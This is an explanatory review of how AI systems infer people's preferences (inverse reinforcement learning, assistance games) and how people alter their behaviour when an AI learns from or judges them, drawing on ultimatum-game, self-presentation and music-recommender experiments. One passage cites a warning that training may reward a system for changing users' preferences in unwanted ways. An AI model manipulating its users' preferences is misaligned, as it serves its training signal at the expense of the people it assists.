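# How people change their behaviour toward an AI assistant that learns from watching them

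## How does an assistant infer what a person wants, and what does it assume about that person?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Recommender systems infer preferences from clicks and listening times, household robots from demonstrations and corrections, and chatbot developers from people's choices between two answers. All of them need a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given goal would act. The usual assumption is that the person acts as if nothing were learning from them.

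Many people choose partly to influence what a system will recommend later. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a Spotify listener who skips a song they like, a guilty pleasure, because they fear that playing it through will bring them too many similar songs. In the paper's experiment with a purpose-built music player, people did change their behaviour when they expected it to affect later recommendations. If the service treats the listener's skip as a sign of dislike, its record of their taste will be wrong even if its calculations are correct.

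### From an action to a goal

Ng and Russell posed the general problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and looks for the behaviour that scores highest. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that this behaviour was optimal, but even then many different reward functions fit it, just as somebody who fills a kettle may want tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle. The field still faces this problem.

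One way to handle this is to keep several candidate goals and give each a probability. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed this approach as an account of how people infer one another's goals, and an assistant can follow the same steps. It starts with a list of candidate goals and a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the person has done anything. The human model then gives the probability of the observed action under each goal. Using Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies each goal's prior by the probability of the action under that goal, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Researchers call these new probabilities the assistant's belief.

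Everything the assistant learns from an action comes through the human model, so its form matters. The most common choice is the Boltzmann model, also called the noisily rational model:

P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′, θ))

Here θ is the goal, Q(a, θ) is the value of action a to a person with that goal, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ that the person could have taken. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the formula covers comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and switching a robot off, where the alternative is to do nothing. They also gave a reason for the exponential. If all we know is that a person's choices fall short of the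 best by some fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond that. It remains the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers normally treat β as a fixed parameter, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026).

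In the skipped-song example, the listener has two candidate goals, liking or disliking this kind of song, and two actions, play and skip. Suppose playing is worth 1 and skipping 0 to a listener who likes the song, the values are reversed for one who dislikes it, and β is 2. A listener who likes the song then skips it with probability e⁰ / (e⁰ + e²), or about 0.119, and one who dislikes it skips it with probability 0.881. If the listener's history gives a prior of 0.70 for liking this kind of song, one skip lowers that probability to (0.70 × 0.119) / (0.70 × 0.119 + 0.30 × 0.881) = 0.083 / (0.083 + 0.264), or about 0.24. A second skip lowers it to about 0.04.

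Raising β, which means assuming this listener is more rational, makes the assistant reach the wrong answer faster, because each skip multiplies the odds of liking by e to the power −β.

### Users who look ahead

The calculation went wrong because it valued skipping only by the listener's immediate pleasure in this song. Suppose the listener expects that playing the song will bring a run of similar ones, which lowers the value of playing it by 1.5. Playing is then worth −0.5 to a listener who likes the song and −1.5 to one who dislikes it, while skipping is still worth 0 and 1. With β still at 2, the two kinds of listener skip with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99, and the assistant's belief that the listener likes the song moves from 0.70 to 0.63. The skip is now weak evidence, as it should be. Both calculations use the Boltzmann formula and Bayes' rule in the same way and differ only in the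 values that went into them.

A policy is a rule that says what someone does, or how likely each action is, in each situation. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call a user naive if their policy is to pick whatever gives the highest immediate payoff, choosing at random between ties. A naive user behaves the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user predicts what the platform's belief will eventually be under each policy, and picks the policy with the best long-run payoff, less a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour. In the 2024 version of the model, the strategic user maximises total payoff over T rounds, and is therefore naive when T = 1. That version also makes explicit that the user responds to what they believe about the algorithm, so even a badly mistaken belief can determine what they click.

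### The assistance game

The assistant must also choose a policy, which these definitions don't cover. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user and the assistant as players in one game. At each step, both see the state of the world, s, and act. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the user's action a_H, the assistant's action a_R, and the user's goal θ. Only the user knows θ, but the assistant has a prior over it and sees what the user does. Both try to maximise the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Researchers now call this an assistance game. Because the assistant's aim is the user's reward, a robot that learns that someone craves coffee in the morning has a reason to make them coffee, but no reason to want coffee for itself.

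A best response is the policy that does best given the other party's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that classic inverse reinforcement learning is the assistant's best response to a user who acts expertly and in isolation, as if no robot existed. The Boltzmann versions are the best response to a user who also acts in isolation, but noisily. Inverse reinforcement learning is therefore the correct way to interpret one particular kind of user. The same paper proved that, in general, a user who shares the game with such an assistant can do better by not acting in isolation.

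An earlier model by Fern and colleagues (2014) also had a hidden goal, but it treated the user as part of the environment. Practical systems still tend to do this. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and they assume that the user's policy depends only on the state and the goal. They grant that it could depend on the whole history, but cite the 2016 paper as showing that an optimal user policy of the simpler form exists. The 2016 paper proves only that there is an optimal pair of policies that depend on the current state and the assistant's belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the belief. They write the user's policy as π(a | s, b; θ), where b is the assistant's belief, reasoning that the belief affects what the assistant will do and therefore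 matters to the user. They call a user modelled without b "solipsistic".

An assistant treats its user as stationary when its model of the user leaves out b, the assistant's own belief. Under such a model, the probabilities of the user's actions for a given goal and state stay the same whatever the assistant believes or does. Most such assistants also assume that the user's goal, θ, is constant.

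### Three reasons why behaviour changes

A listener might play ballads throughout March and skip them in May. They may be reacting to the assistant even though their taste is the same. The service may have started sending them dozens of ballads, or they may have read that it counts every completed play and be skipping ballads to lower the count. In both cases, θ in the notation above stays the same and b changes.

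The person may still be learning what they like, and may have played ballads in March just to try them out. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies users like this. In its example, someone tries one desk arrangement after another while a robot watches and concludes that they like the one they use most. Even the assistance game doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that the user knows θ, which represents what they want.

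Chan and colleagues used a bandit, a standard model of repeated choice between options (called arms) whose payoffs can be discovered only by trying them. If the user already knows which arm is best and only slips occasionally, the assistant can copy the user's most frequent choice. The slips average out, so the expected total loss stays finite however long the game runs. Now suppose one arm has a known payoff and the other an unknown one, and the user is a greedy learner who always picks whichever arm has looked best so far. If the unknown arm is better but pays badly at the start, the user retreats to the known arm, and the assistant, which goes by frequency, pulls it too. Once both have settled on the known arm in the same round, neither can learn anything new about the other arm, so they stay there for good. Chan and colleagues proved that this happens with positive probability, so the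 average loss per round never falls to zero. The model is deliberately small, but the mechanism does not depend on its size, because a learner's mistakes depend on what the learner has seen, and the assistant influences what the learner sees.

Users also have to learn about the assistant itself. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models a person whose policy depends on the history of the robot's actions, and who with some probability learns the best response to what the robot does. This kind of learning is hard to separate from reaction, because a user who has just understood how a system works will start to act on that knowledge.

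Finally, the listener may no longer like ballads. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined θ as static, and later work has relaxed this in two different ways. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allow a new preference in every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. When later preferences may depend on earlier rounds, they prove fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn. Other researchers expect people's preferences to depend on earlier rounds in just this way. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that if designers assume static preferences when the system can change them, training may reward the system for changing them in ways the user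 would not have wanted. The same paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and finds that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes a change in the listener's taste from the listener learning what they wanted all along. When someone learns, the assistant can aim at their better-informed preference. But when someone's values drift, or they decide to become different, the later preference is no more informed than the earlier one, and the assistant cannot work out from more data which of them to serve.

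An assistant that sees only plays and skips can hardly tell these cases apart. Changing the assistant's behaviour would help. If the service stopped sending ballads, or credibly stopped learning from skips, a listener who had been reacting to it would start playing ballads again, but one who no longer liked them would not. Few systems run this test on their users, and a human model without b provides no reason to run it.

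### One rule that looks like several

Reaction is the hardest of the three to recognise, because the user may not have changed at all. Suppose a listener follows one fixed rule, which is to play the ballads they like but skip them whenever the assistant starts to send too many. When they play ballads, the assistant sends more, so they start skipping. The assistant then sends fewer, and they play them again. After ten ballads, the log contains five plays and five skips. If the assistant fits a stationary Boltzmann model to this log, the plays and skips cancel exactly and the best-fitting β is zero, so it infers that the listener chooses at random. In fact, the listener followed the rule every time, and the assistant's own recommendations produced the whole pattern.

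Baker and colleagues found the same effect from the observer's side. Suppose a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. If the observer's model allows her only one fixed goal, the only explanation is a low β, meaning that she acts erratically. If the model allows goals to change midway, the observer may infer that she has changed her mind, and if it allows for errands, that she has just posted a letter. Any factor left out of a human model is treated as noise or as a change of goal. In principle, the missing factor can always be added. Cen and colleagues (2024), for example, note that their users can ignore history without loss of generality, because the "item" in front of the user can be defined to include the history. Similarly, the behaviour of a user who reacts to the assistant is regular once the description of the situation includes the assistant.

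Direct evidence of such a rule comes from people who teach. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the last round every dog took the passable route, a detour that avoided the green, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave its first step, on a scale from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). People whose dog had been bad praised the step, giving it 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had been passable or good punished it, with averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

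MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the rule that people rate a step by how much it improves on what the learner usually does. The rule accounts for the praise that the formerly bad dogs received. It fits the passable dogs less well, because their step was no worse than usual and should have scored about zero. Individual ratings also varied widely, and the passable and good groups did not differ reliably from each other. The experiment does establish that the trainers' feedback depended on how the learner had been behaving. An algorithm that doesn't account for this will treat a consistent trainer's feedback as inconsistent.

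So an assistant that treats its user as stationary is wrong, to some degree, about almost everybody. It can still help well with a false model of the user, and the occasional slips in Chan and colleagues' bandit do little damage. The remaining question is which of three things will make such an assistant fail, and under what conditions: the user's reaction to the assistant, learning, or changed taste.

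## Do people behave differently when they know an AI is learning from them or judging them?

MacGlashan's dog trainers changed their feedback because the dog's behaviour had changed, but people also act differently when they are only told that an AI is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on this using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money. If the responder accepts, each gets their share, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers below about 30% of the total, even though they would earn more by accepting. Treiman and colleagues told some responders that their choices would train an AI proposer and told the others nothing about training. The responders who thought they were training an AI were more likely to refuse unfair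 offers.

### Refusing money to teach a machine

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two such experiments. In the first, 213 people each accepted or refused 24 offers of a share of $10. Half the offers were labelled as coming from an AI and half as coming from another participant. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair. The 110 people in the training group were told that an AI would learn from their choices and that they would encounter it in a later session. As a reminder, every round showed them a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". They refused unfair offers more often than the 103 people in the control group, and accepted fair ones about as often. The gap for unfair offers is about a third of a standard deviation, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

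That group stood to gain from training a fairer AI, because it would make them better offers later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group refused as many unfair offers as the people training an AI for themselves, and both groups refused more than the controls, this time by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The effect roughly doubled between two nearly identical experiments, so its size is evidently not very stable. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the project, reports much the same results from a further version in which the trainers learned that nobody in the study would ever meet their AI.

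Refusing an offer cost participants little. At the end, the researchers drew one round at random and paid out 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. Someone who refused every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. People accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and Treiman and colleagues concede that larger sums might have outweighed the wish to train the AI.

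In the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their choices. Those who had trained an AI the first time still behaved as if they were training one. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, although people who like to repeat their earlier answers would produce the same data. Either way, the finding complicates testing the listener who skips ballads by no longer learning from skips. A listener who behaved like these participants would keep skipping, and the service would wrongly conclude that their taste had changed.

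These people may not be strategic users. Those in the first experiment may have been, since they expected to meet the AI again, with a bonus of 15% instead of 5%. But trainers whose AI nobody would meet also changed their behaviour, even though they had no later encounter to influence.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested the motive by changing the AI's role. In three experiments, some participants heard that their choices would train an AI responder, which would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. Someone who wants money should accept every offer in this setup, because they collect the money now and later face an AI that accepts whatever it is offered. Participants still refused unfair offers. The researchers took this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. However, someone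 who had thought hard and decided that an AI should reject unfair offers would also have refused, so the result is stronger evidence against self-interest than against deliberation. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's news report on the 2024 paper, Kool notes that the team did not ask participants why they acted as they did, and that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

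Many of these participants seem to act differently just because something is learning from them, whether or not anything will come of it. That would make them neither naive nor strategic. A designer who stopped modelling people as naive and modelled them as strategic would still misread these participants, by attributing each refusal to a future payoff they were not pursuing.

### Guessing what an AI judge wants

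People who apply for a job want to look good, so they need some idea of what the assessor likes. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, ran twelve studies with 13,342 people and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them. In the first study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached an unspecified task. On a seven-point scale, they rated their analytical approach at 6.00 on average if the assessor was an AI and 5.59 if it was a person. For intuition, the averages were 4.20 with an AI and 4.82 with a person. There is also some evidence from real applications, in which freelancers applied for an event-planning job on the platform Upwork. They rated themselves 4.41 on average on a scale from intuitive (1) to analytical (7) when the advertisement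 announced an AI assessor, and 4.02 when it announced a human one. But the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on Upwork, and the difference was only just significant.

Participants did not know what the AI would reward, so they relied on a common belief that AI gives weight to logic and not to feeling. When asked, they rated the AI's emphasis on analytical traits at 5.79 and a human assessor's at 4.19. Goergen and colleagues point out that this belief may be wrong, since AI systems are getting better at detecting and interpreting emotion. The later model by Cen and colleagues allows for such mistaken beliefs. In a representative US sample of 1,166 people, neither AI literacy nor familiarity with AI reliably changed the effect, but the effect was stronger among younger people.

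Goergen and colleagues tested whether the belief causes the change by altering the belief. They asked people competing for a place in a research pool to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to a score between 10, if all four come first, and 26, if all four come last. In Study 5a, some of the people facing assessment by an algorithm first wrote down why their expectations of it might be wrong. In Study 5b, some wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Study 6 tested an arrangement some employers use, in which an AI does the early screening and a human makes the final decision.

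| Study | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 16 | none |
| 5a | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI, after doubting one's expectations) |
| 5b | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI, after considering its grasp of intuition) |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI screens, human decides) |

*Median score for the analytical attributes; a lower score is a more analytical self-portrait.*

The effect disappeared when people doubted the belief and reversed when they adopted the opposite one. The researchers propose that people show whatever they think the assessor rewards. The instructions in Study 5b called the usual view of algorithms "a misjudgment", which arguably all but told people how to present themselves, but responding to such a cue is consistent with the proposed explanation.

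The differences are small. In Studies 5a, 5b and 6, the experimental condition accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's rankings. A small shift can still matter if an employer applies a cut-off, as Goergen and colleagues illustrate with Study 3. In that study, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, in some cases to a different kind of assessor. If an employer wanted only people who scored above 6 out of 7 on analytical approach, 27% of the participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns. The selection was hypothetical, though, and the scores are people's own descriptions of themselves. The change of assessor probably does not account for all of the 27%, because the average score was already close to 6 and some people would cross the cut-off just by answering the same questions on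 another day.

Study 3 also included people who described themselves with no mention of assessment, the closest these studies come to a baseline. They scored 5.42 on average, against 5.60 for people facing a human assessor and 5.85 for people facing an AI. AI assessment therefore raised the score by 0.43 points over no assessment. Human assessment raised it by 0.18, so the other 0.25 depends on the assessor being an AI.

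Describing oneself as analytical takes no effort, so these studies leave open whether people also work differently. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Half the participants knew that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the other half knew that a graduate student would. Those writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group, which suggests that they got more outside help, including from chatbots. However, the pasting rates depend on rather few people, because 26 participants across both groups pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and account for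 roughly three quarters of all the pasted captions.

The effect on quality is less clear. ChatGPT and the graduate students graded every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave higher grades to the captions written for a human (6.32 against 6.05), while the students gave slightly higher grades to the ones written for ChatGPT (5.07 against 4.97). When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, ChatGPT and the students both gave higher grades to those written for a human. This comparison may be misleading because the choice of judge itself affected length, so people who wrote long captions for a human may differ from those who wrote equally long ones for ChatGPT.

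These findings are consistent with those of Goergen and colleagues, and extend them from how people describe themselves to their effort and use of tools. They also give another case in which people may have misjudged the assessor. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants kept their captions short for the graduate students because they expected people to prefer concise writing. In fact, 100 extra characters raised the grades the students gave by about 1 point, and the grades ChatGPT gave by only half a point.

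### Machines that learn nothing

A simpler explanation of all these results is that people treat machines differently whether or not the machine is learning. There is good evidence that they do. Almog and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 162 experiments with computer players, and *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier reviews and experiments found that people become more selfish and try to exploit the machine.

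Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five economic games. Sometimes the other player decided, and sometimes ChatGPT decided on that player's behalf, with the player's money still at stake. The researchers had collected ChatGPT's moves in advance, so it could not learn from participants. Participants still trusted the other side with money less often when ChatGPT decided (62% of the time) than when a person did (74%). They also cooperated less often with ChatGPT (49%) than with a person (56%) in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

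In another group, participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision. They expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT often, and others did so 41% of the time. If participants had weighed the odds, their behaviour should have fallen somewhere between the two cases, but they behaved much as they would with a person. People seem to change their behaviour only when told explicitly that their partner is a machine. This fits badly with a human model in which users adjust their behaviour gradually as the probability that an AI is involved rises.

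People's reactions also depend on how the AI behaves and which country they are from. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people exchange messages and then play the prisoner's dilemma. Each person had a new partner in each of ten rounds, so they had no reason to teach a partner anything for later. People cooperated less with selfish AI agents, and with agents that always cooperated, than with other people. But they cooperated about as much with agents instructed to balance their own interest against the common one, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a person, while people in Japan treated the two alike.

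People may be mean to a machine because it is a machine, or because nobody receives its winnings and so nobody loses out. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* describes an experiment designed to separate these two explanations. Some participants played with a person and others with a machine whose earnings went to its programmer, to another participant, to the machine itself or to no one. A last group received no information about the earnings.

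To isolate the effect of learning, a study has to keep the machine the same and change only whether it learns. The 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues come close. Trainers and controls both received half their offers from an AI and half from people. Who made the offer had no detectable effect, but being told that an AI was learning did.

The direction of the effect supports the same conclusion. In most of the earlier ultimatum experiments that Treiman and colleagues review, people accepted more unfair offers from a machine than from a person. TechRound, a technology news site, reports an experiment in which 49.2% of people accepted 10 cents from a supposed AI and 37.5% accepted the same offer from a person. People who think they are training an AI accept fewer unfair offers, so a general habit of tolerating unfair offers from machines cannot explain their behaviour.

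The basic comparison in the assessment studies lacks this control. When Goergen and colleagues or Almog and colleagues replace a human judge with an AI, they change both the judge and what participants think it values. Studies 5a and 5b partly make up for this by comparing groups that all face an algorithm and differ only in what they have been led to expect from it.

### Learning or just watching?

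Treiman and colleagues' design does not rule out the possibility that the trainers were reacting to a feeling of being watched, since they saw a picture of a webcam in every round and the controls did not. Researchers call it the Hawthorne effect when people change their behaviour because they know someone is studying them. The name comes from experiments in the 1920s at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago, where output supposedly rose whenever the experimenters changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the original lighting data and reported in 2011 that this pattern was not there, though they found hints of a subtler effect.

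Even when observation changes behaviour, it does not affect everyone in the same way. Almog and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which monitoring beyond a certain level reduced effort, and a field experiment in call centres whose results were consistent with workers cheating when they calculate that they will benefit. The general claim that people behave differently when watched is therefore too vague to predict that they will refuse a $3 offer or call themselves analytical.

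Observation alone does not fully explain the results of the assessment studies. The same algorithm judged both AI groups in Study 5a, but they presented themselves differently because they expected different things of it. Observation alone remains a serious possibility for the ultimatum game, and it is more plausible because trainers refused unfair offers even when nobody would ever meet their AI. A further control group could settle the matter if its members saw the same webcam picture but were told that a person, perhaps a student of bargaining, would learn from their choices. If they refused as many unfair offers as the trainers did, the effect would have little to do with AI.

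Unlike the machines in these experiments, a chat assistant that remembers past conversations or can see the user's screen helps the person it is learning from, possibly for months. The user might withhold an embarrassing fact or rephrase a question to reveal less about themselves. The experiments measure neither behaviour, and their results suggest different guesses about how users would act. Goergen's participants tried harder to look good for an AI assessor than for a human one, which suggests that users would be guarded. Almog's participants pasted in more text when the judge was an AI, as if they minded its opinion less, so users might instead be franker with an assistant than with a person.

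A test could give everyone the same assistant and tell only some of them that it will remember what they say. Comparing the assistant with a human confidant instead would again mix the effect of talking to a machine with the effect of talking to one that learns. The test could also turn the memory off for everyone halfway through. If the persistence that Treiman and colleagues found carries over to conversation, users who had learned to be careful would stay careful, and the developer could not tell from their later behaviour how they would have talked to an assistant that had never had memory.

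## How do users of recommender systems steer what they are shown?

Some of Treiman's AI trainers changed their behaviour even though they would never encounter the AI they were training. People who use a recommender system have a reason to steer it, because what it learns from them affects what they are shown later. Cen and colleagues built their music player to test whether people steer a recommender for this reason.

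### The music-player experiment

On a real service, behaviour and recommendations change together. If a listener presses "like" more often and also gets better songs, the likes may be attempts to steer or signs of enjoyment. Cen and colleagues prevented behaviour from affecting recommendations by drawing every song at random from a bank of 196 chart songs. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump around within it. The study recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways.

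The experiment's six groups differed only in the instructions they read. Half the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm for music discovery, which would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study aimed to learn what the general population likes. Everyone then did a warm-up session, using the player as they would use Spotify. Before the second session, one group in each half read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third read nothing new.

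The design follows from the 2023 model by Cen and colleagues, in which only a strategic user considers how the algorithm works and how many rounds remain. The messages change what users believe about the algorithm, and the promise of recommendations adds a later round in which users benefit from their earlier choices. If no users were strategic, all six groups would behave alike.

People gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average after reading that likes count, about 3 more than the group that read nothing new. Those who read that listening time counts gave 6.4, about 3 fewer than the uninformed group. The messages also affected how many people barely used the buttons. The share who gave at most one like or dislike was 4% in the "likes" group, 15% in the uninformed group and 23% in the "listening time" group.

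People who want to communicate through listening time should stay longer on songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, so their listening times should vary more. The variation rose in the "listening time" group and fell in the "likes" group, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06 for both). So there is good evidence that people neglect a signal when they think it counts for less, but only weak evidence that they switch to the other signal.

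The promise of recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, make 3.0 more fast skips (within the first five seconds of a song) and click 6.9 more times on the rest of the dashboard, for example to pause or jump ahead. They spent roughly a quarter less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were training the algorithm, moving through songs quickly to give it more feedback instead of settling down to enjoy the music.

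Speed also inflates the count of likes and dislikes, because someone who gets through more songs in five minutes has more songs to rate. The promise of recommendations did not significantly raise the number of likes and dislikes per song, whereas the effects of the two messages remained on that measure. About 15% of people gave at most one like or dislike whether or not they expected recommendations, but the share who gave more than 20 rose from 6% to 17% with the promise.

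### Strategy, habit or helpfulness

The model also implies that information about the algorithm should matter mainly to people who expect recommendations, since only they gain by adapting to it. Cen and colleagues found no sign of this, as the messages affected both halves of the sample about equally.

The sample was large enough to rule out the strict version of the prediction, that the "likes" message works only on people who expect recommendations. The message raised likes and dislikes by 0.32 on average, on the logarithmic scale of the paper's regression. Under the strict version, the effect would have been about 0.64 for the half of people who expected recommendations and zero for the other half. The estimated gap between the two halves is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.17, so a gap of 0.64 is very unlikely, though the study could have missed a modest one.

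Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought habits from real platforms. Someone who steers Spotify every day may steer an experimental player too, even with nothing to gain. The uninformed group's behaviour fits this account. Its members were told to behave as they would on Spotify, and they used the like and dislike buttons more than the "listening time" group did, as if they already assumed that likes count. The promise of recommendations also led frequent users of music services to give 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 for infrequent users, though frequent users may just care more about getting good recommendations.

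Habit is a less convincing explanation of how people responded to a message they had read a minute earlier. They may just have been trying to help the researchers. If researchers want to learn people's taste and mention that they are looking at likes, an obliging participant will use likes to show their taste.

This comes close to the standard objection to such experiments, that participants did what they thought the experimenter wanted. Cen and colleagues give three answers:

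- The promise of recommendations did not tell people which behaviour to change, and nobody mentioned dashboard clicks, yet these went up. This is their best answer, although a participant who hears that an algorithm is trying to learn their taste might well decide to be more active in general.
- The messages changed behaviour that they did not mention. The "listening time" group gave fewer likes without any instruction about likes. Cen and colleagues also cite the reverse effect, of the "likes" message on listening time, but that is one of the two results that missed significance.
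- People under 35 responded to the promise with more extra fast skips than older people did (5.6 against 1.3), and a wish to please should not depend on age. But young and old might try to please in different ways, and both groups gave more likes and dislikes.

The promise is therefore better evidence than the messages that people plan ahead. The messages better show that behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm, which may matter more to someone designing a recommender. Although the songs came from the same random pool, one sentence of instructions nearly doubled the number of likes and dislikes.

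### What users say they do

After the sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, and gave an example of each. ChatGPT sorted the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, 47% of people clearly described steering real platforms, 28% did not, and 25% of answers were unclear. The 47% has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the ChatGPT sessions, so a single session could easily have given a figure near 30% or 65%. The examples in the question may also have prompted people to describe steering.

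*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) uses a plainer questionnaire, with separate questions on whether people have ever interacted with an item to see more like it and whether they have ever avoided interacting with one to see less like it. People can also answer "unsure". Self-reports can also miss steering altogether. In the music-player experiment, people who said they had not changed their behaviour between sessions still gave more likes after the "likes" message, and the effect was not significantly smaller than among people who said they had changed their behaviour.

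The written answers are more useful for understanding how and why users steer their recommendations. Some want to help the algorithm, others to hide something from it, and others to protect their profile from clicks that don't reflect their taste.

| Aim | What the user does | What a recommender infers if it assumes a naive user |
|---|---|---|
| Help | Likes a song they hate because they love the band | They like the song (wrong) and the band (right) |
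| Help | Leaves a playlist of one genre running for a day or two | They listen to that genre all day |
| Hide | Withholds a like from a song they enjoy, to avoid more by the same artist | They are indifferent to the song |
| Hide | Likes videos they dislike and dislikes videos they like, to stay unpredictable | Their taste is broad or erratic |
| Hide | Searches for something embarrassing in a private window | Nothing |
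| Protect | Opens a friend's link in a second account | Nothing about their main profile |

*Tactics that participants described to Cen and colleagues.*

Some of these tactics do more harm than others to a recommender that assumes naive users. Protecting a profile helps the recommender, because the remaining clicks are a better guide to the person's taste. Falsely liking a song by a favourite band does little damage if the system generalises from songs to bands. Withholding likes is worse, because the system loses true information and may treat a missing like as indifference. People can use private browsing to hide their activity or to protect their profile, and the platform cannot tell which, because it ideally receives no data in either case.

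Users also steer with actions that were not designed as controls. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Twenty-one had used the "Not interested" button, 20 had deliberately ignored posts or swiped past them, and 19 had searched for a topic to change their feed. Twelve had left a platform for a while or switched to another, in one case to let the system "cool down". Only two mentioned likes as a way of steering. One talked loudly about a topic near the phone, hoping the app was listening.

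People used different methods for different goals. Li and colleagues counted 29 instances of people seeking more variety, and 24 of these involved ordinary actions such as searching and swiping. Of the 12 instances of people trying to get rid of offensive or low-quality posts, 10 involved dedicated controls such as "Not interested", reporting or blocking. One woman swiped past posts because she feared that too many "Not interested" marks would keep the posts from people who needed them. The model of the strategic user leaves out this concern for other people's feeds.

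A platform cannot easily tell from its logs which actions were meant to steer the feed. Someone who searches for a new hobby may want to learn about it, or may want their feed to stop showing the old one. Several of Li's participants complained that searching for a single piece of information had filled their feeds with posts they no longer needed. They had not been trying to steer their feeds, and the system gave the search too much weight.

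Only two of these 34 people had taken steps to protect their privacy, both by turning personalisation off. Privacy looks like a more common motive in studies that ask about it. *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026) describes 13 interviewees who tried to obscure the profiles that platforms had already built, by browsing unrelated content, swiping fast, deleting their history or reinstalling apps. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers how they manage YouTube's recommendations and counted 43 mentions of private browsing and 31 of deleting cookies. The volunteers were already privacy-conscious, so these counts are better evidence of which methods people use than of how common those methods are.

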